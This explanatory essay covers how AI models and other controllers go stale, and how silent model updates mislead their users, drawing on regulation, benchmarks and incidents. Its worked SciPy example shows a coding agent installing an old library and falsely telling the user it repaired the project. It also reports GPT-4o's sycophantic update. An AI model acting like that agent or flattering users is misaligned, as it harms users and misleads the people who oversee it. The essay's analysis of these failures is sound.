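The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes when they first submit a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the agency authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

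Under one possible plan for the ward alarm, the manufacturer would refit the model every year to the latest five years of adult records, using the same inputs. The manufacturer would release the new version only if it caught at least 80 per cent of deteriorating patients, stayed silent for at least 90 per cent of the others, and recognised every case in a fixed set of rare emergencies. The impact assessment would include the effects of a rise in the number of alarms. The plan would not cover adding a laboratory test as an input.

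Such plans suit expected drift better than surprises. A yearly refit can handle a slowly ageing population, but a pandemic would require a faster response, perhaps with new inputs or very few records. A manufacturer cannot get around this by listing every possible change in advance. *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes draft guidance for devices in general, in which the FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". This limit makes the plan checkable but leaves unforeseen changes to the slower process.

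A plan protects patients only if the manufacturer follows it. Leveson reports that Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk checked that Shell had the right written procedures, but they made only a few spot checks to see whether staff used them. The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI devices. In August 2026, FDA officials published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

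The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Before selling one, its provider has to show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. An organization that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrains a purchased model in ways the seller did not plan for might have to arrange the assessment itself.

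These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply.

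Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning limits its guidance to models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. To improve a frozen model, developers submit a new version.

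Freezing a model has the advantage that every aircraft runs the version the engineers tested. Freezing suits models of something stable, such as how a wing responds to air, but would suit models used in hospitals less well, because treatments and record-keeping can change within months. Even in aviation, a frozen vision system that recognises runways could go out of date if airports changed their lights or markings.

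All these rules deal more directly with unsafe updates than with missing ones. A manufacturer may need new approval to change a model but usually doesn't need it to keep a stale one in use, although the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A change plan could reduce this imbalance by also stating when the manufacturer must act. For the ward alarm, it might require the manufacturer to find the cause and then correct, restrict or withdraw the model if fewer than 30 per cent of alarms are true for two months in a row.

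## What happens when a language model's knowledge stops at a fixed date?

Most language models in service are frozen, like the models that aviation regulators accept. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. The text ends at a date that developers publish as the model's *knowledge cutoff*, and people then use the model for months or years. Many use it as an *agent*, a program that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Such an agent is a learned controller whose process model starts to go out of date at the cutoff, before anyone can use it.

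### Stated and effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff is usually the date of the newest training text, so it is a poor guide to how much of the text is old. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted the words of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicted best.

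The developers of RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but the model best matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019. Web pages gathered in 2023 include many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions before 2023. Developers try to delete duplicates, but miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, closely matched the dataset's March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, partly because its makers deliberately included that copy three times.

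This method needs the probability that a model gives to each word, which companies often keep private, so for commercial models researchers ask about dated events and look for the point where the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has a stated cutoff in mid-2024, but its answers were much worse for events from September 2023 onward. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events from February 2023 and to 0.05 for events from December 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. When asked, gpt-oss-120B gave September 2021.

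Newer models have later cutoffs, and a model's stated cutoff is not always later than the point where its knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month. It fitted the results with a curve that starts high, declines and then stays low, and took the first month at the low level as the end of the model's knowledge.

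| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The boundary marks the end of the decline, so a model can also lack a lot of information from the months before it. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. The boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. Some of the dates are imprecise. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, Haiku 4.5's boundary ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. *HindsightBench* (2026), which uses a different method, estimates October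 2024.

### Two sources of belief

A language-model agent's beliefs about whatever it controls come from its parameters and its *context*. The context is the text the model is processing, including the user's request, documents, search results and the output of commands. Reading up-to-date text works as feedback because it updates the agent's information about the current state without retraining.

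Text can also correct a learned relation, which a thermometer cannot do. The heating controller could not learn that somebody had insulated the building, but a language model can read a note about the work and allow for smaller heat losses. The correction lasts only while the note is in the context, because reading it does not change the parameters. The next session starts from the old assumption unless the agent reads the note again.

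### Old versions and withdrawn functions

Software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, change often enough to make this problem easy to measure. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks that needed a library but didn't name one, and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an out-of-date version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29 per cent), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39 per cent).

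The rate of out-of-date versions depended mostly on whether the agent looked the version up. For Python and JavaScript packages, the agents mostly used install commands that fetch the newest release, and neither agent declared an old one. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, has no such command, so both agents typed the version from memory, and it was out of date in all 60 runs. They used version 4 of one common component when the newest was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, Opus's rate falls to 12 of 116, about 10 per cent. Not all of these choices were mistakes, because the agents sometimes picked an older release for compatibility.

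An old version of a library usually still runs, so the agent gets no warning that it is old, even though it may contain security holes that the newest release has fixed. A withdrawn function does produce an error. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correct description of a change is enough to prevent such errors. They gave 11 models a note on each of 270 changes in Python libraries and asked for a working example. About 75 per cent of the programs used the updated function, and 43 per cent of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66 per cent.

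Stale knowledge explains only part of this result. Among the programs that ignored the change, 16 per cent called the old function, while 42 per cent left the function out. The models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are also well behind current ones. The share of programs that ran rose by 11 percentage points when the models were prompted to reason first or to check their work afterwards.

### What year is it?

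Models also learn an assumption about the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave open models sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" and found the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was" as the next word. Across 13 models, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) changed the year a model gave when asked directly in 94.6 per cent of tests, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7 per cent.

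An assumed date can also keep a model from using newer facts it has learned. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province for at most 11 per cent of old addresses. The best three, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so for 51 to 55 per cent. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised six models to 100 per cent.

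These models had learned both maps and answered from the old one by default. Phan and Nguyen concede that a question naming an abolished district can reasonably refer to the old map, which may explain some of the answers. But DeepSeek's model and Claude Haiku 5.5 often gave the old province even when the question used only names that were still valid.

Putting the date in the system prompt worked much less well. Without step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. With reasoning, a date in the question eliminated these answers in seven of eight models. Offering the models a tool to fetch the date helped little, because five of six models without reasoning never called it.

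Agents in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) did much better. When a user returned to an old conversation without giving the date, agents that reasoned before answering checked a clock in 93.5 per cent of replies. A question about whether a planned event has happened clearly depends on today's date, while a question about an address gives less reason to check.

### When the text contradicts the parameters

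Experiments disagree about whether a language model follows its stored knowledge or the passage it is given when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In a 2021 study, models kept their stored answer 47 per cent of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed a fluent passage that contradicted their stored answer 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

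Following the text in the context is not always right either. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required stored knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the context included a plausible passage contradicting that knowledge. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a search that returned a wrong identifier, which replaced the correct one the model had learned.

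The text given to a model may also be old. Phan and Nguyen gave models an old and a new passage about the same place. Seven small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers in 14 to 30 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent for five models that did. Those five models also differed from the others in size or provider, so knowledge of the reform may not be the only reason for the gap. Agents can also keep old text in their own notes. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a study whose analysis of failures suggests that agents with summaries of earlier versions relied on outdated information about which tools existed instead of checking the current list.

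Even correct, current text in the context may not change what a model does. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

### One failure through the control loop

SciPy, a scientific library for Python, used to offer a function called `scipy.histogram`. Its developers withdrew it and told people to call `numpy.histogram`, from another library, instead. Suppose a coding agent learned the old interface and has to add a chart to a project with a recent version of SciPy:

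1. The agent writes a program that calls `scipy.histogram`.
2. It runs the program, and Python reports that SciPy has no such function.
3. The agent still assumes that the function exists, so it concludes that the project's copy of SciPy is damaged.
4. It installs an old version of SciPy, and the error disappears.
5. It tells the user that it has repaired the project.

The feedback in step 2 was accurate and immediate, but the agent updated the wrong part of its process model. It changed its belief about the project's state, when the mistake was in a relation, namely which library provides the function. The unsafe control action is step 4, which removes later fixes and may break other code. The error message then disappears, which seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Checking the installed library or its release notes would have revealed the real cause.

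Strong agents often suspect a changed interface. *Update from Hell* (2026) ran agents on 203 tasks in which an upgrade had broken a project. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex explicitly considered an incompatible change in 191 of them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode did so in 76. But the tasks were about upgrades, so the agents had more reason to suspect a changed interface than in the SciPy example.

Failures without an error message are harder to notice. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose written instructions were out of date. An old test command could run no tests and still report a pass. The agents recovered in 130 of 133 encounters, typically within two further steps, but their final reports did not reliably mention the outdated instruction, so the next agent would encounter it too.

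### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Part of the process model it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving current text | The current state, and relations while the text is in the context | The stored belief |
| Checking each action automatically | One kind of fact, every time it matters | Facts that no reliable record covers |
| Stating the date | One state variable | What has changed since the cutoff |
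| Editing stored facts | One stored relation | Related beliefs, which may not change with it |
| Further training | Many stored relations | Changes after the new cutoff |

Retrieval is the most widely applicable remedy, and models have become fairly good at deciding when to use it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on 90 to 92 per cent of questions about news from after their cutoffs, but on only 2 of 200 general questions. Stronger models also seem to make better use of what they find. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), retrieved documentation helped the full GPT-4.1 write version-specific code for seven of ten libraries, but helped its smallest version for three.

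The automatic check that Sharma and colleagues built compares each version the agent declares with the official package registry, so it does not depend on the agent's judgement. It blocks an old version with a message giving the newest one, and the agent then tries again. Of the runs that began with an old version, 39 of 42 with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek ended on the newest release.

Stating the date in a prompt is easy but has side effects. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date. Switching between two plausible dates in the system prompt changed whether the answer was right for a median of 6.6 per cent of questions. Total scores changed by about 2 points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled. In the Vietnamese tests, adding a date to the question made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3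 place some unaffected addresses in a neighbouring province.

Editing changes selected parameters directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to shift the year implied by a model's verbs, but the year the model stated hardly changed. Further training on text with altered years moved the year implied by the verbs to the target in only one of eight models. Training on a large body of new text is more thorough, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that it can erase earlier knowledge.

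Developers have shortened the gap between a model's cutoff and its release, which Li and colleagues measured at about eight months for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about four for Haiku 5.5. Newer models are also more likely to use what they know. Of the nine Claude releases that knew about the Vietnamese reform, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 named the new province alone in more than 10 per cent of answers when the question had no cue.

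### What a search cannot repair

Searching helps a model only if something prompts it to search. *Look It Up* (2025) found that models sometimes failed to search even when a question contained explicit signs that the answer changes over time. Many questions contain no such signs. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The EU had set its limit at that level in February 2024, but nothing in the question suggested a recent change in the law. The model applied older, less protective US thresholds and did not warn that its information might be out of date.

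The newest version of a text can also be the wrong one for a question. According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), web search tends to return the current version of a statute even when the question is about the law before an amendment. The paper recommends a collection of dated versions, with software that selects the one in force at the relevant time.

Like the registry check, this works even if the model doesn't suspect that anything has changed, but somebody must first decide which facts can go out of date. An employer could keep a short list of legal exposure limits and have ordinary software add the current limit for lead to every request that mentions it. Somebody would also have to update the list when the law changes.

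## What happens when the model changes and its users are not told?

People who rely on a controller have a process model of it too. They learn which of its answers to trust, what its alarms mean and when to overrule it. An update can make that knowledge stale, especially a *silent update*, one that its users or operators do not hear about. The loss of contact with the SOHO spacecraft in 1998, one of Leveson's examples of asynchronous evolution, began with a silent change to a short sequence of commands.

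### A procedure that kept its name

Leveson writes that the operators had not heard about the change. But according to the investigation board's report (NASA/ESA, 1998), the operations team made the change itself and told nobody at NASA, ESA (which owned the spacecraft) or Matra Marconi Space (which led its construction).

The SOHO spacecraft, which observes the Sun, had three gyroscopes for measuring its roll, and they wore out with use. Gyro A sensed roll in the spacecraft's emergency mode, and gyro B raised an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast. Until February 1997, a command sequence called A_CONFIG_N only reconfigured the gyros after a calibration. That month the team added an option for it to stop gyro A, but did not rename it. The usual sequence for stopping the gyros also switched on a software function that restarted gyro A in an emergency, and the new option left out that step.

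Nobody used the option for 16 months. On 24 June 1998 the day's script included it, but scripts listed only procedure names, so a quick review would not have shown that gyro A would stop. That evening an error in another sequence made gyro B report 20 times the true rate of roll, and SOHO entered its emergency mode. The team corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. The control system then calculated a roll that was not happening and fired thrusters to cancel it, which set the spacecraft rolling. Gyro B measured this roll correctly, but gyro A showed none, so the staff decided that gyro B was faulty and switched it off. They lost contact with SOHO shortly after midnight.

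The board found that checking gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss. Like the coding agent that blamed a damaged library, the staff received accurate feedback and changed the wrong belief. Engineers later recovered the spacecraft, and by December all its instruments were collecting data again, but it no longer had a spare roll gyro, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998).

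### When a better model makes a worse team

The change to SOHO's procedure contained a mistake, but an update that improves a system can also mislead its users. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she knows she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor goes on trusting it for them.

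Bansal and colleagues tested this idea by paying online workers to play a game. The workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Accepting every label also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money was to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

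Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some workers, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to label correctly. The first kind of update improved the workers' results, but the second made them worse than if Marvin had never improved, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

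A worker who knows that Marvin fails on blue squares, which are a fifth of all objects, earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new errors affect 15 per cent of objects, none of them blue squares. If she carried on as before, she would accept 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100 objects, and her earnings would fall to 0.2 cents per object.

The game made relearning easy because workers saw the result of each decision at once. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient has returned. But Bansal and colleagues designed the task so that nobody could become good at it, whereas a doctor may recognise a bad prediction from her knowledge of medicine.

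They measure the problem with a *compatibility score*, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850, but only 720 of the old 800 survive:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
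| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new model is right on 720 of the 800 cases the old model got right, so the compatibility score is 90 per cent. Accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent, but users meet 80 errors in cases where they had learned to trust the system. Ninety per cent is not especially good, because the score would be 85 per cent even if the two models' errors were unrelated.

The 80 errors do the most harm to the users who understood the old model best. Users who accepted every answer now make 150 errors instead of 200. Those who had learned exactly when to do the work themselves go from no errors to 80, and they gain nothing from the 130 cases that the new model has learned to handle, because they still do those by hand.

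Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each model on 200 examples and its update on 5,000. The AUROC rose in all six tests, but the compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 per cent. Few real updates add so much data at once, so routine retraining probably turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

Ordinary training ignores which cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues propose minimising a different quantity:

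new loss = *L* + λ × *D*

Here *L* is the usual measure of error, and *D* is the same measure counted only on cases that the old model got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice. In tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which helped some users far more than others. In one group of six users, the best method improved the trade-off by 4 to 60 per cent.

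### Did ChatGPT get worse?

A company that sells a language model as an online service can change it for all its customers at once. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were then the models behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
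| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on prime numbers, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In the coding test, GPT-4 wrote better code in June but put formatting marks around it, so a program that ran the output directly would have failed. In the search test, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer in March but did not put it in the format that the surrounding software expected, and a later update fixed this.

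Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The June version must therefore have got between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent of the questions wrong that the March version had got right, which corresponds to a compatibility score between about 90 and 95 per cent. Some answers would have changed without any update, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. On an opinion survey, Chen and colleagues found that the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 27 per cent of questions. When the same version was asked twice, its answers differed on 2.8 per cent of questions for March and 7.0 per cent for June.

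Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed with the many readers who took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Their article, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust afterwards with cheaper training called fine-tuning. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, but every number in the test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the way it guessed had changed. They also objected that the coding test had penalised formatting without checking whether the code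 was correct.

The later version of the study, the source of the figures in the table, adds composite numbers and the test of code without extra text. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers still falls sharply, perhaps because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 per cent of which have such a factor. The March version of GPT-4 may have been able to spot small factors but not to test numbers without them.

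The study gives good evidence that the models' behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that they lost ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself says it is very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. But customers depend on behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people work hard to find prompts that suit their purposes, and that these can stop working when a model's behaviour drifts, even if its abilities are intact. In STAMP's terms, the relation the customer has learned between requests and responses is out of date. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, and thought the lack of release notes was perhaps the bigger story.

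### Changes that providers did not foresee

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

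OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. Before release, the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the trial. Since flattery pleases users, the trial was a poor way to detect it.

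OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little information. Even in better notes, the company could not have described a flaw it had not found. But when the model suddenly began to agree with users, they could easily have concluded that their ideas had improved, and a dated notice would have given them a reason to suspect the model instead.

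Providers can also change a service by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made some of its Claude models' answers worse during August and early September. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text, and in its worst hour affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests had not shown the problems users were reporting. The company could not have warned customers about a change it did not know it had made, so users' complaints were an important source of feedback.

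More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) graded how often ChatGPT reinforced or pushed back on delusional or conspiratorial ideas from a user played by another language model. The paper compared August 2025 results from a separate benchmark, SpiralBench, with its own October tests of the same model name in OpenAI's API, the interface that lets software use the model directly. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had completely reversed, though some of the difference may reflect how each group tested. Customers can tell from the name, gpt-5-chat-latest, that the model can change, but not when.

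Kirgis and colleagues also found that API tests can poorly reflect how a model behaves on the chat website. GPT-4o behaved harmfully nearly twice as much through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. OpenAI's documentation had presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models. An auditor who relied on them would have misjudged what ordinary users were experiencing, even if the model had not been updated.

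### Cars that change overnight

Many new cars can download software wirelessly, so a car may behave differently from one day to the next. Bansal and colleagues mention such *over-the-air updates* to Tesla's Autopilot as a problem similar to the doctor's. Suppose that a commuter's route has 100 bends and her lane-keeping system fails on four of them, which she has learned to steer herself. After an update, the system fails on only two bends, but they are ones it used to handle. She now faces two unexpected failures instead of none, and may discover them only when the car leaves its lane.

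Drivers can struggle to understand these systems even without updates. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people keep track of automated systems, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences. Her 2017 study describes problems with driver training, difficulty forming an accurate mental model of the car, and confusion about which mode it was in. One driver's observations do not show how common these problems are, but an expert would probably understand the car better than most owners.

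Names also affect what drivers expect. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, 48 per cent of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For four other Level 2 systems, the figure was 33 per cent or less. An update that changes a system but keeps its name does not correct such expectations, as with SOHO's command sequence.

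Telling drivers about a system's limits may not be enough either. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 drivers correct, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The drivers' understanding became more accurate over three drives in six weeks, but they tended to forget limits they had read about and never encountered. A driver might likewise read an accurate release note about a rare failure and forget it before the failure happens.

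### Keeping users' models up to date

The most direct protection is a *pinned version*, a fixed, dated copy of the model that customers can keep using until they choose to change. OpenAI offered these snapshots in 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained that it kept them for only a few months. A pinned model also keeps its old knowledge and weaknesses. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a well-known trick for getting round GPT-4's restrictions worked on 78 per cent of sensitive questions in March and 31 per cent in June, so a customer who stayed with the March version would have kept the weaker defence. Even a pinned model can behave differently if the provider's servers develop a fault like the ones Anthropic described.

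Release notes take little effort, but their value depends on their content. A note reporting that accuracy had risen from 95 to 98 per cent would increase the doctor's trust just when she needs to be careful. A note advising her to check predictions for elderly patients would be much more useful. To write it, the developer has to compare the two versions' errors as well as their average accuracy. Someone also has to send the note to the people who need it. SOHO's operations team recorded its change, but in an internal document that it did not normally send to NASA, ESA or the builder.

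Customers can also run *regression tests*, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. A company might save 100 cases that the current model handles correctly and try them on every new version. If an update breaks one case in ten, about ten will fail. If it breaks one in 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will fail. Random variation makes small changes harder to detect. If a model's answers differ in 3 per cent of cases from one run to the next, about three of the 100 will differ even without an update.

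*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test for changes in a model's behaviour. The test first compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure noise, then counts a later difference as a change only if it is larger than that noise. Kaplan asked two small open models hundreds of questions on topics such as accepting human oversight, before and after training them on harmful medical advice. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour clearly shifted but the overall score did not move, so a customer should look at separate scores for the behaviours that matter.

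Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. When one model was allowed to reason before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning switched off they grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A customer who switches reasoning off therefore needs to test the model that way too. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately and did not study real updates by providers, so the results do not show how often hidden changes occur.

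A notice period makes testing practical, particularly if the old and new versions are both available for a few weeks. The customer can then run both on the same cases and review only the cases where they disagree. In the earlier example, if every question has a yes-or-no answer, the two models disagree on 210 of the 1,000 cases, and checking those is enough to find all 80 new errors.

Some users will also need retraining. After the SOHO accident, the board recommended a review of how procedures change, including how users learn of a change and how they train on the new version. Training users on every change suits a small team that changes procedures a few times a year. A hospital could not retrain hundreds of nurses every time a supplier adjusted an alarm, so it would need to train them only on updates that create new errors in cases where they rely on the alarm. The compatibility score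 helps identify those updates.

Car makers in many countries, including EU members and Japan but not the United States, must tell users about updates under UN Regulation No. 156. Before an over-the-air update, they must make information available that includes the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take, and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. Afterwards, drivers must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what changed, and whether the manual has changed too. The regulation requires only that the information be available, so a manufacturer can comply even if the driver dismisses the message without reading it. Still, a similar rule for AI models would have barred OpenAI from leaving the GPT-4o update unannounced.

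### Why providers change models without notice

Providers have reasons for updating often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, each of which could combine many small adjustments. Supporting every combination would require a provider to keep many old versions running on expensive hardware. Some fixes are also urgent. If people find a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, a month's notice would leave the weakness open and might show attackers where to look. And customers notified of every small adjustment might stop reading the messages, as nurses may stop answering an alarm that sounds too often.

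These arguments support fast updates better than silent ones. A provider can fix a dangerous weakness at once and announce the change afterwards, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. Changes to tone or code formatting are rarely urgent, so customers could have a few weeks to test them first. The hardest changes to handle are those that look too small to mention. The GPT-4o update looked that way to OpenAI, which has since promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, even those it considers subtle, and to explain their known limitations.
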